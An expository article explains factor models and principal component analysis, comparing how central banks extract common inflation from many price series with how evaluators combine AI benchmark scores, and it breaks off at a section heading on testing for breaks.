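# Estimating a shared capability trend from many noisy AI evaluations, and its limits for safety

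## Separating a shared signal from item-specific noise

Factor analysis is a family of statistical methods for inferring an unobserved quantity, the factor, from the way many measurements vary together. Adachi (2022), in *Factor Analysis Procedures Revisited from the Comprehensive Model*, traces the idea to the psychologist Charles Spearman and its modern form to Louis Thurstone. Economists use it to estimate how much of the movement in hundreds of prices is general inflation. AI evaluators now apply related methods to benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. For instance, the research organisation Epoch AI combines 41 benchmarks into one scale of general capability, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). People use such scales to look for signs that AI progress is speeding up. They would also like to use them to detect dangerous capabilities, but whether this is possible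 depends on what the shared number captures and omits.

In both fields, each measurement mixes the shared signal with a good deal of noise. *Inflation report finds prices rose faster than expected before midterms* (Cameron, 2026) reports that US consumer prices rose 0.6% in September 2026 and 0.4% in October. Fuel drove the September figure, and without food and energy the rise was 0.3% in both months. *Price pressures persisted in October* (Brown, 2026) shows that the monthly change had swung from 0.87% in March to −0.42% in June. Judging whether prices in general are accelerating requires deciding how much of this variation to ignore.

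*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) lists several defects in benchmarks: test questions that leaked into training data, wrong answer keys, selective reporting by developers, and scores that shift when someone paraphrases a question. Some of these flaws average out across many benchmarks of the same ability, which is the hope Kearns describes, but others do not.

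### Two tables of the same shape

An economist's data form a table with one row per month and one column per price series. An evaluator's data can be arranged the same way, with one row per AI model and one column per benchmark. The figures here are invented, and the two tables share only their layout.

| Month | Rent, % change | Petrol, % change | Phone plans, % change | Model | Maths score | Coding score | Science score |
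|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jan | 0.3 | 1.2 | 0.1 | A | 20 | 30 | 45 |
| Feb | 0.4 | −0.8 | 0.2 | B | 35 | 35 | 40 |
| Mar | 0.3 | 0.5 | −3.0 | C | 50 | 55 | 60 |
| Apr | 0.5 | 2.1 | 0.3 | D | 65 | 60 | 50 |
| May | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.2 | E | 80 | 70 | 55 |

In March, the price of phone plans drops by 3% while rent and petrol prices move as usual. Models with high maths scores also have high coding scores, and science scores track these less closely. Unlike models, months come in a fixed order at equal intervals, which will matter later.

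### The one-factor equation

The simplest model of such a table has a single factor:

$$x_{it} = \lambda_i f_t + e_{it}$$

Here $x_{it}$ is the measurement in column $i$ and row $t$, expressed as a deviation from the column's mean: the change in price $i$ in month $t$, or the score of model $t$ on benchmark $i$. The factor $f_t$ has one value per row. The loading $\lambda_i$ has one value per column and expresses how strongly that price or benchmark responds to the factor. Their product, $\lambda_i f_t$, is the common component, and the remainder $e_{it}$ is the idiosyncratic component. If maths has a loading of 12 points and coding a loading of 8, a model one unit higher on the factor should score 12 points more in maths and 8 more in coding. Barigozzi (2022), in *Principal Component Analysis for High-Dimensional Approximate Factor Models in Time Series*, sets out the general version with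 several factors. Only $x_{it}$ is observable; the analyst has to infer everything on the right-hand side. (For benchmarks the straight line is itself a simplification, because no score can pass 100%. Item response theory, a family of models from educational testing, uses an S-shaped curve instead.)

Given the loadings, least squares yields an estimate of the factor for each row:

$$\hat f_t = \frac{\sum_i \lambda_i x_{it}}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

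A plain average gives each column the same weight. This estimate weights each column by its loading, so a benchmark that barely responds to the shared factor has little effect on the result. The loadings come from the table itself, and a column that moves with many others gets a large one. Taking the weights from the data is the method's attraction, but it also calls for caution, because how closely a column moves with the others doesn't measure its importance. In price data, rent can take up a third of a household's budget and still load weakly on the shared factor. Similarly, a test of whether a model can help build a weapon may matter more than every other column, but its loading depends only on how it moves with them.

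The equation does not determine the factor's scale or sign. Doubling every loading and halving every factor value leaves their products unchanged, so no data could favour one version over the other. Reversing the sign of both doesn't change the fit either. Analysts set the scale and sign by convention. According to Barigozzi, the most common choice is to give the factor a variance of one, and for a capability factor it is sensible to have higher values mean greater capability. A model with a factor value of 2 is therefore not twice as capable as a model with a value of 1. The common component does not depend on these choices. For this reason, *Large datasets for the Euro Area and its member countries* (2024) uses only the common component and does not try to identify the factors behind it.

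### Principal components and the variance share

The usual way to estimate loadings is principal component analysis (PCA). In *Principal component analysis*, Jolliffe and Cadima (2016) define the first principal component as the weighted sum of the data columns that has the largest possible variance, where the squared weights must add up to one. Without that restriction, larger weights could increase the variance without limit. Each later component is the weighted sum with the most variance among those uncorrelated with all earlier components.

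Variance depends on units and spread, so analysts commonly standardise each column first by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. In the invented scores, maths would otherwise account for 62% of the total variance simply because its scores range most widely. After standardising, every column has a variance of one. The weights $a$ then solve $Ra = \ell a$, where $R$ is the table of correlations between columns and $\ell$ is the variance of the resulting component. The component's share of the total variance is $\ell$ divided by the number of columns.

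Across the five invented models, maths and coding scores correlate at 0.98, coding and science at 0.75, and maths and science at 0.60. The first principal component accounts for 2.56 of the total variance of 3, or 85%. Its weights are 0.59 for maths, 0.62 for coding and 0.52 for science.

| Model | Plain average of the three scores | First principal component |
|---|---|---|
| A | 31.7 | −1.80 |
| B | 36.7 | −1.58 |
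| C | 55.0 | 0.84 |
| D | 58.3 | 0.74 |
| E | 68.3 | 1.80 |

Models C and D swap ranks mainly because the scores are standardised, since the weights are nearly equal. Science scores span only 20 points, so C's 10-point lead there counts for twice as much as D's 15-point lead in maths. Whether it should depends on why the spread is narrow. Science points may be hard to gain, or the science benchmark may be poor at distinguishing between models, and PCA cannot determine which explanation is correct.

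Multiplying back gives the common component in ordinary points. Model C's position on the first component predicts a science score of about 53.5. It scored 60, so the remaining 6.5 or so points are idiosyncratic.

Naming a component is a matter of judgement. Jolliffe and Cadima apply PCA to nine measurements of 88 fossil teeth. The first component accounts for 78.8% of the variance, and all its loadings have the same sign, so it is a weighted average of the measurements, which they interpret as "overall size". That interpretation is uncontroversial for teeth. Calling a component of benchmark scores "general capability" is the same kind of interpretation, but there is less to check it against.

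The first principal component's share of the variance measures how far several columns reduce to one. In *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026), seven language models scored the same texts on a range of constructs. The first component explained 85% of the variance for sentiment but only 60% on average, so replacing the seven scores with one would lose a lot of information. If $p$ standardised columns all correlate with one another at $r$, the first component's share is $r + (1-r)/p$. Seven uncorrelated columns would therefore still give 14%, and a share of 60% corresponds to a typical correlation of about 0.53.

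PCA also differs slightly from the factor model. A principal component is a sum of whole measurements, errors included, while a factor model gives each column its own error term. Kearns criticises PCA-based capability estimates for ignoring measurement error and so overfitting to the benchmarks used. Adding columns makes it easier to separate the common component from the idiosyncratic ones, but Barigozzi shows that they become fully separable only as the number of columns grows without bound. Hundreds of prices come closer to that limit than forty benchmarks do.

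### What averaging removes

In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) calculates the standard error of a single score on HumanEval, a programming benchmark with 164 questions. If a model answers half of them correctly, its score has a standard error of 4 percentage points. By the same formula, the standard error would be 10 points on a benchmark of 25 questions.

Suppose an evaluator averages $N$ benchmarks, each with error variance $\sigma^2$, and the errors of any two benchmarks correlate at $\rho$. The variance of the average is the sum of $N$ variances and $N(N-1)$ covariances, divided by $N^2$, which simplifies to

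$$\sigma^2\left[\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{N}\right]$$

*Dealing With Ratio Metrics in A/B Testing* (2019) gives the full proof. *Hear Both Sides* (2026) adds that when the correlations differ between pairs, $\rho$ can stand for their average.

If $\sigma = 10$ points, $N = 40$ and the errors are independent, the variance of the average is 100/40 = 2.5 and its typical error is about 1.6 points. With a modest correlation of 0.2 between the errors, the variance is 100 × (0.2 + 0.02) = 22 and the typical error is about 4.7 points. The average of these 40 benchmarks is then only as precise as an average of between four and five independent ones. Going from 40 benchmarks to 400 would cut the typical error to 0.5 points if the errors were independent, but only to 4.5 points with the correlation, and adding more benchmarks would not bring it much lower.

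A shared error does more than survive averaging: it enters the common component. Let $u_t$ be an error that lifts all of one model's scores in proportion to the loadings. Then

$$x_{it} = \lambda_i (f_t + u_t) + v_{it}$$

where $v_{it}$ is the error that remains separate for each benchmark. Nothing in the table distinguishes $f_t$ from $u_t$. In the extreme case of forty benchmarks that contain no ability at all, only errors correlated at 0.2, the first component would still take 22% of the variance. The econometric theory excludes such cases by assumption. The standard method of separating the two parts, as *Approximate Factor Models with Strongly Correlated Idiosyncratic Errors* (2019) explains, requires that idiosyncratic components correlate weakly across series. *Dealing with idiosyncratic cross-correlation when constructing confidence regions for PC factors* (2024) conjectures that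 violations do more harm when the factor itself is weak.

Many benchmarks use a language model to judge another model's answers, which can introduce shared errors. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, measured the sources of uncertainty in 141 graded responses from AILuminate, a safety benchmark. The choice among three judge models accounted for 43.8% of the variance, and disagreement between judges over particular items for another 16.7%. Prompt wording contributed less than 0.5%. Adding judges reduces the error from judge choice, which adding test items does not. Using three prompts and three judges instead of one of each cut the projected standard error by 49%, at nine times the cost. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that language models' mistakes correlate substantially, and more so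 for the more accurate models, so even a panel of the best judges may well share errors.

Some shared errors don't affect comparisons. If a judge grades every model 5 points too generously, subtracting the column mean removes the error. Shared errors distort comparisons when they are common to the columns but differ between the rows, as when a judge overrates one developer's style of answer on every benchmark it grades. Price data has a similar problem when something disrupts a whole month. The US government shutdown of 2025 interrupted price collection, and a year later, as Cameron notes, the statisticians had no October 2025 report from which to calculate an annual rate. If they had filled the gap with one rule for all series, the rule's error would have looked like a common movement in prices.

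### Two meanings of "item-specific"

The term $e_{it}$ combines measurement error with a specific factor, which is real but belongs to one item alone. The two should be treated differently. Adachi returns to an older version of the model that splits each measurement into a common factor, a specific factor and an error. The more common version merges the last two, and there is little alternative when the data are a single table with one reading per cell.

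Sijtsma and Pfadt (2021), in *Part II*, give the deliberately silly example of adding up a person's shoe size, intelligence and blood sugar. The three have almost nothing in common, so a common factor would explain almost none of the variation. Yet each would come out much the same on a second measurement, so nearly all the variation specific to each one is real rather than measurement error.

In practice, a single item-specific movement can combine a real change with a measurement artefact. *Common and idiosyncratic inflation* (Luciani, 2020), an analysis of 146 US price series, classifies the collapse of wireless telephone prices in March 2017 as idiosyncratic. Those prices fell at an annual rate of 52%, partly because Verizon and AT&T had brought back unlimited data plans and partly because statisticians had changed how they measured wireless services. The distinction hardly matters to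 a central bank, which should respond to neither, but it matters to an evaluator who wants to know what a particular model can do.

Repeated testing can help separate a model's real strengths and weaknesses from chance, and AI evaluators can repeat tests more easily than psychologists can. A person remembers the first sitting of a test, as Wang points out, while a language model can answer the same question afresh any number of times. Reruns show how much the answers vary at random, but measuring the luck in which questions the benchmark contains requires new questions of the same kind. A gap between actual and predicted score that persists across both reruns and new questions is a real strength or weakness.

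*Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) makes this kind of comparison for 14 AI models scored on 950 metrics. The first component explains 80% of the variance, against 9% in shuffled data. A one-factor fit leaves a typical residual of 0.082, three times the median measurement error of 0.027, so most of the residual is real variation rather than measurement error. This variation is spread over many small components and does not form a second general ability. Discarding the remaining 20% of the variance as noise would mostly lose information about what individual models do unusually well or badly.

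## Extracting common inflation from many prices

Central banks act on inflation by changing interest rates, and the usual estimate is that prices take one to three years to respond (Giannone and Matheson, 2007, *A New Core Inflation Indicator for New Zealand*). A bank that raised rates because of a brief jump in petrol prices would therefore restrain the economy after petrol had become cheap again. Banks instead want to know underlying inflation, which *Underlying inflation measures* (Bańbura, Bobeica and colleagues, 2023) defines as the part of price growth that is widespread and persistent, and so indicates where the overall or "headline" rate will settle in the medium term. No price survey records underlying inflation, so economists have to estimate it.

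### Why dropping food and energy is not enough

The usual shortcut is core inflation, the inflation rate without food and energy. It is easy to explain, and food and energy prices swing more than most. But temporary shocks hit other prices too. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US price index for life insurance fell by 55% in one month and rose by 121% in the next, returning almost exactly to its starting level. Luciani attributes a swing in monthly core inflation from −0.56% to +0.72% to this one series. *The Common Component of CPI* (Khan, Morel and Sabourin, 2013) notes that rising car insurance premiums pushed up several core measures in Canada in 2002 and 2003. Analysts can exclude more prices, and in Germany they often drop travel and clothing too, but such a list only covers the prices that caused trouble in the past.

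Cecchetti (1997), in *Measuring Short-Run Inflation for Central Bankers*, tested whether excluding food and energy reduces noise. The data were monthly changes in 36 components of the US consumer price index (CPI), each measured as a deviation from a three-year average of overall inflation. Cecchetti built 10,000 artificial months by drawing one past deviation at random for each component, then measured how much each way of averaging varied across those months. Excluding food and energy made the result slightly noisier, with a standard deviation 2% above that of the full index. A trimmed mean, which discards the largest and smallest price changes each month regardless of component, had a typical error more than 15% below that of the full index. Extreme price changes are far more common than a normal distribution would imply, and they occur in every part of the basket.

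Excluding prices can also discard early signals of where inflation is going, as Ciftci and Wieland (2025) warn in *Underlying inflation measures for Germany*. If the excluded prices rise faster than the rest for many years, as food and energy prices did in the euro area, core inflation will be too low on average.

### From one common trend to large panels

The factor approach to inflation goes back to Bryan and Cecchetti (1993), in *The Consumer Price Index as a Measure of Inflation*. They wrote the change in each price as $p_{it} = m_t + x_{it}$, where $m_t$ is common inflation and $x_{it}$ is the movement of price $i$ relative to the others. This is the one-factor equation with every loading set to one. A price index with fixed spending weights $w_i$ then measures

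$$\sum_i w_i p_{it} = m_t + \sum_i w_i x_{it}$$

The index equals common inflation only if the last sum is zero, and Bryan and Cecchetti argue that on average it is not. For example, households in a hypothetical economy split their spending equally between two goods. The relative price of the first rises by 6% and that of the second falls by 4%, so households shift their spending until the shares are 40% and 60%. The relative movements cancel when weighted by the new shares, since 0.4 × 6 = 0.6 × 4, but an index that still uses the old shares rises by 1% even though common inflation is zero.

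To reduce weighting bias, Bryan and Cecchetti weighted each price by the strength of its inflation signal relative to its noise, using a dynamic factor model to estimate the weights. They estimated that weighting bias in the US index averaged about 0.6 percentage points a year between 1967 and 1992. It was large in the first 15 years and insignificant after 1981. But if statisticians miss quality improvements in most goods at once, the resulting error in measured prices enters the common component whatever the weights.

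Cristadoro, Forni and colleagues moved to large panels in *A core inflation index for the euro area*, which circulated in 2001 and appeared in a journal in 2005. Their index uses almost 450 series, including industrial production, labour market, financial and monetary data as well as disaggregated prices. They smooth the data both across series and over time.

The size of the panel helps with a problem of timing. The natural way to smooth inflation is a moving average centred on the current month, but half of that average lies in the future. An average of past months is available at once, but lags behind. Giannone and Matheson explain the way out with three series and one shock $f_t$. Suppose the shock reaches an early series at once, headline inflation after one month and a late series after two:

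$$\chi_{\text{early},t} = f_t, \qquad \chi_{\text{headline},t} = f_{t-1}, \qquad \chi_{\text{late},t} = f_{t-2}$$

Today's value of the early series then equals next month's headline inflation, and today's value of the late series equals last month's. Averaging these two values with this month's headline inflation gives a centred three-month average without waiting for next month's figure. Late series can be dropped because past values of the other series can replace them, but nothing can replace the early series.

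### One estimate, step by step

Luciani estimates common inflation in the United States from monthly consumer prices between January 1995 and June 2019. The most detailed suitable list had 178 price indexes, but 53 of them were derived from sources shared with other indexes. For example, the indexes for bicycles, pleasure boats and private aircraft all used one price series for sports vehicles. Indexes derived from the same series move together perfectly, and a factor model could wrongly attribute this shared movement to general inflation. Luciani merged the 53 indexes into 21, which left 146, and reports that skipping this step changes the estimate severely.

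1. **Take price changes.** Each series becomes a monthly percentage change, $\pi_{it} = 100\,(P_{it}/P_{i,t-1} - 1)$. Price levels would be useless here, since nearly all of them rise over the decades and so correlate for that reason alone.

2. **Put the series on one scale.** Khan and colleagues and Giannone and Matheson standardise every series before estimation, so that volatile prices such as petrol do not dominate. The step matters less for a method like Luciani's, which estimates a noise variance for each series.

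3. **Estimate the factor and the loadings.** A statistical criterion points to a single common factor. The computation alternates between two tasks: with provisional loadings it estimates the factor, and with that factor it re-estimates the loadings by regressing each price on it. It repeats this until neither changes much.

4. **Compute each series' common component.** This is the change each price would have shown without shocks of its own.

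5. **Add up with spending weights.** Common core inflation is $\sum_i w_{it}\chi_{it}$, where $\chi_{it}$ is the common component of price $i$ and $w_{it}$ its share of core spending. If rent has a common component of 0.3% and takes 20% of that spending, it contributes 0.06 points. Food and energy help to estimate the factor but do not enter this sum, so the result still captures any effect of oil prices on other goods.

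The common component accounts for only 5.7% of the monthly variance of an average price series and 8.6% of the variance of the core index. Its share of the core index's variance is largest, at about a quarter, for swings that last between one and five years, and is only 3% for swings shorter than six months. Most of the variation in US core inflation, even over several years, is therefore specific to particular prices.

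Between 2010 and 2019, twelve-month core inflation moved within a range of 1.2 percentage points, while its common component stayed within a range of 0.4. Idiosyncratic shocks lowered core prices by a cumulative 0.27 points in the first three months of 2019, then raised them by 0.20 points over the next three. Anyone who watched only the core index would have seen inflation slow down and then speed up, though little of either change was shared across prices.

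### What the dynamic version adds

A static factor model treats each month separately, so shuffling the months would not change the loadings. The dynamic version uses their order in two ways. Prices may respond to the factor with a delay, which in Luciani's main specification is up to two months:

$$\chi_{it} = \lambda_{i0} f_t + \lambda_{i1} f_{t-1} + \lambda_{i2} f_{t-2}$$

The factor also has a memory: its value this month depends partly on its recent values. So does each idiosyncratic component.

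The memory makes it possible to use a Kalman filter, a rule for updating an estimate as data arrive. Each month the filter forecasts the factor from its past, compares the forecast with the new prices, and moves the estimate part of the way towards them. For a single price series $y_t$ with a loading of one, the update is

$$\hat f_{t} = \hat f_{t|t-1} + K\,(y_t - \hat f_{t|t-1}), \qquad K = \frac{P}{P + \sigma^2}$$

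where $\hat f_{t|t-1}$ is the forecast, $P$ the variance of its error and $\sigma^2$ the variance of the noise in the price. Say the forecast is 0.2%, the price rises by 0.6%, and the noise variance is four times $P$. Then $K$ is 0.2 and the new estimate is 0.28%. A noisier price would move it less. A related procedure, the Kalman smoother, goes back over earlier months in the light of later data, so past estimates can change too.

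Lags matter in Luciani's monthly data, especially for energy. The factor explains 2.9% of the variance of energy prices if they can respond only in the same month, and 22.2% if the model allows two months of delay. Whether an oil shock counts as general inflation or as specific to fuel therefore depends partly on how many lags the model includes. For Canada, Khan and colleagues tried three dynamic models and found results almost identical to those of plain PCA, probably because they use twelve-month price changes, which already spread every shock over a year. Nir, Haberkorn and Cascaldi-Garcia (2021), in *International Measures of Common Inflation*, also use twelve-month changes. Their model has no lagged loadings, and its estimate for Canada closely follows the Bank of Canada's. But Barigozzi, Hallin and colleagues (2021) report that their dynamic indicator for US core inflation outperforms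 one based on principal components.

### Shared movements and lasting ones

Factor models sort price movements by whether they are shared. Central banks also care whether they last, and the two can differ. Financial markets offer a case in which they coincide. A company's shares may trade on several exchanges at once, and Joel Hasbrouck, in a 1995 paper on price discovery, modelled the price in each market $i$ as

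$$p_{it} = m_t + s_{it}, \qquad m_t = m_{t-1} + u_t$$

Here $m_t$ is the efficient price, the value of the share given the information available, and $u_t$ is the effect of the latest news. The efficient price is a random walk, so news changes it permanently. The term $s_{it}$ is noise from trading in one market, such as the effect of a large order, and it fades. Prices in different markets can't drift far apart, because traders would buy in the cheaper market and sell in the more expensive one. This is a strong economic argument for setting all loadings to one here.

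Suppose a share trades in two markets. If good news raises its value from 100 to 102, the price rises to 102 in both markets and stays there. If someone then sells a large block in one market, the price there may drop to 101 and recover within the hour. During the drop, the price of 102 in the other market suggests that the drop is noise, and the recovery confirms it.

We can also separate news from noise by how prices change over time. If the noise is independent from one period to the next, with variance $\sigma_s^2$, and news has variance $\sigma_u^2$, the price change over $k$ periods has variance $k\sigma_u^2 + 2\sigma_s^2$. With both variances equal to one, noise makes up two thirds of the variance over one period but only a seventh over twelve. Noise also makes successive price changes negatively correlated, because a price that noise has pushed up tends to fall back. Proietti (2006),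 in *Measuring Core Inflation by Multivariate Structural Time Series Models*, applies the same structure to consumer prices, where all series share a random-walk trend in inflation and each also has temporary noise. When the noise is independent across series and all respond equally to the trend, the best estimate gives less weight to noisier series.

Hasbrouck used this structure to measure how much of the variance of $u_t$ originates in each market, which indicates where news first enters the price. Also in 1995, Jesús Gonzalo and Clive Granger used it to construct the permanent part as a weighted sum of current prices, choosing the weights so that the remainder has no lasting effect on any of the prices.

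A change in consumer prices can be shared across items without being lasting, or the reverse. A temporary cut in sales tax lowers most prices at once, while a permanent fall in the price of phone calls affects only one item. Filtering out idiosyncratic movements removes the fall in phone call prices but not the effect of the tax cut.

### The euro area, Canada and New Zealand

The European Central Bank's Persistent and Common Component of Inflation (PCCI) applies both filters. In *PCCI*, Banbura and Bobeica estimate a dynamic factor model on about 1,000 detailed price series from 12 countries to find the common component of each series. Any series can be written as a sum of waves of different lengths, and the PCCI keeps only the waves in the common component that are longer than three years. It then combines the filtered series using spending weights. Energy prices stay in the basket, and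 the method removes only their estimated temporary and idiosyncratic movements. Ciftci and Wieland explain that the ECB averages estimates from many specifications to produce the published figure, so it doesn't rely on a single number of factors. The Banque de France (2024) has since added a version for France.

The Bank of Canada's measure is much simpler. Khan and colleagues take 54 series that cover the whole consumer basket, standardise their twelve-month changes and extract the first principal component. They do not filter out short-lived movements, but they remove the effect of changes in sales and other indirect taxes from the data beforehand. To express the component as an inflation rate, they multiply it by the standard deviation of total CPI inflation and add the mean.

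New Zealand's factor measure lies between these two. Giannone and Matheson use quarterly data on 228 detailed price series, together with headline inflation and two other aggregates. They choose four factors because each adds more than 10% to the variance explained, and they remove cycles of up to nine quarters. They report the slow common component of headline inflation itself, so they do not need to add up the parts.

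| Measure | Price changes | Factors | Cycles removed | How it becomes an inflation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States (Luciani) | Monthly, 146 series | 1 | None | Sum with spending weights |
| Euro area (PCCI) | Monthly, about 1,000 series | Average of many specifications | Under 3 years | Sum with spending weights |
| Canada | Twelve-month, 54 series | 1 | None | Rescaled to total CPI |
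| New Zealand | Annual, 231 series each quarter | 4 | Up to 9 quarters | Slow common part of headline inflation |

A common factor can differ greatly from the aggregate. The Canadian component explains about a fifth of the variance of the 54 series, but its correlation with total inflation excluding indirect taxes is just 0.02. Restaurant meals, rents and personal care load heavily on it, while new cars, which make up 7% of the basket, move against it. Khan and colleagues conclude that shocks to particular sectors mask the common signal in total inflation. But the correlation would also be low if the component mainly measured the prices of domestic services, and nothing in the price data rules this out.

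The common factor can be checked against the wider economy, because in theory general inflation rises when demand is high relative to the economy's capacity. In the Canadian data, a one-point increase in the gap between actual and potential output raises the common component by about 0.1 points five quarters later. Luciani finds that common inflation in the United States falls when unemployment is above its normal level, but finds no detectable response in the idiosyncratic part. Neither effect is large, but they are evidence that the factor tracks something beyond the co-movement used to define it.

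### How central banks judge the measures

Nobody observes underlying inflation, so estimates of it cannot be compared with a true value. Central banks instead judge a measure indirectly, by whether it is smoother than headline inflation, has the same long-run average, and predicts headline inflation a year or two ahead. Ciftci and Wieland apply these criteria to Germany. Their forecast errors below are for inflation 24 months ahead, relative to a forecast that repeats the current headline rate.

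| Measure for Germany | Standard deviation to 2019 | Average gap to headline, to 2019 | Forecast error to 2019 | Forecast error with real-time estimates, 2018–2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headline inflation | 0.79 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Without food and energy | 0.52 | −0.38 | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| PCCI | 0.28 | +0.26 | 0.80 | 0.81 |

The PCCI is clearly smoother, and up to 2019 it also predicts better. Its predictive advantage nearly disappears in the last column, where the model could use only the data available at the time. In that column, an index of only prices that seldom change did slightly better than either measure, at 0.78. Bańbura and colleagues also place the PCCI among the best measures for the euro area, but they don't account for data revisions.

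None of the criteria is sufficient alone. A constant is perfectly smooth but gives no information about the present. Giannone and Matheson give a milder example, an exponentially smoothed index whose standard deviation of 0.29 was well below the 0.46 of the trend it was supposed to follow. Matching the long-run average means little for the Canadian measure, whose average equals that of total inflation by construction. Predicting future headline inflation is an imperfect test because future inflation also depends on shocks that no measure of the present could capture.

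Estimates of common inflation also need to be timely, because one that turns a year late is of little use for setting interest rates. Giannone and Matheson compare their indicator with a two-year average of inflation centred on the current quarter. Over 1997 to 2005, the indicator had a correlation of 0.95 with this average and did not lag it, while the weighted median of price changes lagged by three quarters and inflation excluding food, petrol and administration charges lagged by two. When estimated using only the data available at the time, the indicator lagged by one quarter. For Germany, Ciftci and Wieland find that the PCCI signalled the rise in inflation at the beginning of 2021, somewhat before the traditional measures did.

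Part of that lead comes from the PCCI's use of monthly changes rather than from its factor model. Bańbura and colleagues note that most other measures use twelve-month changes, which still include the prices of a year ago and so respond late. A fair test of what the factor model contributes would compare measures that use the same kind of change.

### Weights that come from spending

The last step of both Luciani's estimate and the PCCI uses weights from outside the model. These weights are shares of household spending, which statistical offices measure, so an economist cannot simply alter them to get a different answer. They also limit how much the choice of series can distort the result. If a statistical office splits rent into two series, each gets part of the old weight and the total weight on rent stays the same.

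Bryan and Cecchetti saw weighting prices by spending as a source of bias, and the Canadian factor doesn't use spending weights. But both measures can still be compared with headline inflation, which is weighted by spending. Bryan and Cecchetti could state the difference in percentage points a year, and the Bank of Canada uses total inflation to set the scale of its factor.

Household spending shares determine how much each price counts in a consumer price index, but benchmarks have no equivalent weights. No survey records what share of "capability" consists of mathematics, coding or scientific knowledge, and weights based on usage data would understate the abilities that matter most for safety, because people rarely use them. The weight of each ability therefore depends on which tests the analyst includes and how many of each kind. Adding a second mathematics benchmark, for example, gives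 mathematics more influence in both a plain average and a principal component, unless the analyst offsets it.

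## When the common price component is unstable or spurious

Spending weights limit how far the choice of series can distort a price index, but they don't affect the loadings, which depend only on how prices moved together in the past. When that pattern changes, the estimate of common inflation changes too, even for past months whose prices are final. Near-duplicate series and slow trends can also produce a large common component even when prices have little or nothing in common.

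### Canada's revised estimates

CPI-common is the official name of the factor measure that Khan and colleagues developed for the Bank of Canada. In 2016 the Bank made it one of three preferred measures of core inflation, along with a trimmed mean and a median of price changes. In *Underlying inflation*, a speech given as deputy governor, Mendes (2025) says that the three measures worked well for the Bank before the pandemic, but that CPI-common became hard to use in real time once inflation surged.

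The Bank estimates the model afresh each month on all data since 1990. This usually changes past figures only modestly. But when the data for August 2022 came in, the estimate for July rose from 5.5% to 6.0%, as Sullivan (2022), in *Examining recent revisions to CPI-common*, reports. The 55 price series behind the measure are final when they first appear, so the whole revision came from the estimation. The published figure is

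$$\text{CPI-common}_t = \hat\alpha + \hat\beta \hat F_t$$

where $\hat F_t$ is the factor, $\hat\alpha$ the average rate of total inflation, and $\hat\beta$ the change in total inflation that goes with a one-unit change in the factor. Each of the three estimates can move. To separate their effects, Sullivan started from the data up to December 2019 and added one month at a time. The factor itself accounted for about half of the recent revisions. Average inflation rose by only 0.07 percentage points and contributed little, so most of the rest came from $\hat\beta$. If the factor stands three standard deviations above its mean, a $\hat\beta$ that is 0.1 higher adds 0.3 points to that month's figure.

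The factor changed because its loadings changed. Between December 2019 and August 2022, 35 of the 55 loadings rose and 16 fell. The largest increases were for goods and travel, such as vehicle rental, furniture and petrol, while the loadings of child care, education and local transport fell. The share of components with negative loadings fell from a fifth before the pandemic to 9% by August 2022. In Khan and colleagues' data, the common component was almost uncorrelated with total inflation, but Sullivan's regressions imply a correlation of about 0.55 in the data up to 2019 and 0.75 up to August 2022. CPI-common had mostly tracked the prices of services, which reflect conditions within Canada, but Sullivan warns that it became harder to interpret it this way.

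The revised figures were probably better than the first ones, because they agreed more closely with the Bank's other two measures. But a central bank has to act on first estimates. Mendes, discussing a gap between inflation measures in 2025, noted that half a percentage point can decide whether the Bank holds or cuts interest rates.

In October 2022 Global News reported that the revisions had reduced the measure's credibility, but that the Bank still supported it. The Bank had dropped it from its preferred measures by the end of that year, according to Mendes. Statistics Canada still published it in November 2025, but no longer described it as preferred.

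Tests on calmer data would have given little warning. In US data for 1995 to 2019, when little happened to shift the loadings, Luciani found that revisions to common core inflation were only a third to a half as large as revisions to published core inflation.

### How a change in loadings imitates a second factor

Suppose one factor $f_t$ drives all prices, with loadings $\lambda_i^{(1)}$ up to some month and $\lambda_i^{(2)}$ afterwards. Define $g_{1t}$ as equal to $f_t$ before the break and zero after it, and $g_{2t}$ as zero before the break and equal to $f_t$ after it. For every month in the sample,

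$$x_{it} = \lambda_i^{(1)} g_{1t} + \lambda_i^{(2)} g_{2t} + e_{it}$$

This is an ordinary model with two factors and fixed loadings. PCA uses only the covariances over the whole sample, and these cannot distinguish it from a model with one factor and a break. If the factor has variance $\phi$ throughout and a share $\tau$ of the months comes before the break, the covariance matrix of the common components is

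$$\Psi = \phi\left[\tau \Lambda_1\Lambda_1' + (1-\tau)\Lambda_2\Lambda_2'\right]$$

where $\Lambda_1$ and $\Lambda_2$ are the columns of old and new loadings. Each product has rank one, which means that a single factor can account for it. Their sum has rank two, and therefore needs two factors, unless $\Lambda_2$ is a multiple of $\Lambda_1$. If $\Lambda_2 = c\Lambda_1$, the sum reduces to $\phi[\tau + (1-\tau)c^2]\Lambda_1\Lambda_1'$, and one factor is enough. In that case the data cannot show whether all prices became $c$ times as sensitive or the factor's own swings became $c$ times as large. Breitung and Eickmeier (2009), in *Testing for structural breaks in dynamic factor models*, give the general rule: $r$ factors whose loadings break $k$ times look like $(k+1)r$ factors.

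An invented example shows what happens when an index keeps only one component. In the first half of the sample, two services have loadings of 1 on the factor and two goods have loadings of 0. After a break halfway through, all four have loadings of 1. The factor has a variance of 1, and there are no idiosyncratic movements. PCA on the pooled data finds two components, which explain 87% and 13% of the variance. The first gives each service a weight of 0.60 and each good a weight of 0.37. These weights are wrong for both periods. The table compares price changes in a month when the factor equals 1 with the common component implied by the first principal component.

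| | Actual change before the break | Estimated common component | Actual change after the break | Estimated common component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each service | 1 | 0.72 | 1 | 1.17 |
| Each good | 0 | 0.45 | 1 | 0.72 |

Every movement in this example is common, but the estimate treats part of each one as idiosyncratic. The index also rises from 1.20 to 1.95 even though the factor has the same value. Keeping the second component would correct the table completely, so an analyst who only wants to divide each price change into common and idiosyncratic parts can use more factors. Someone who wants a single number for common inflation has a harder problem. Breitung and Eickmeier suggest splitting the sample at the break and estimating each part separately, but a central bank can rarely do that in time because it takes years to accumulate enough data after the break.

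### Testing for a break

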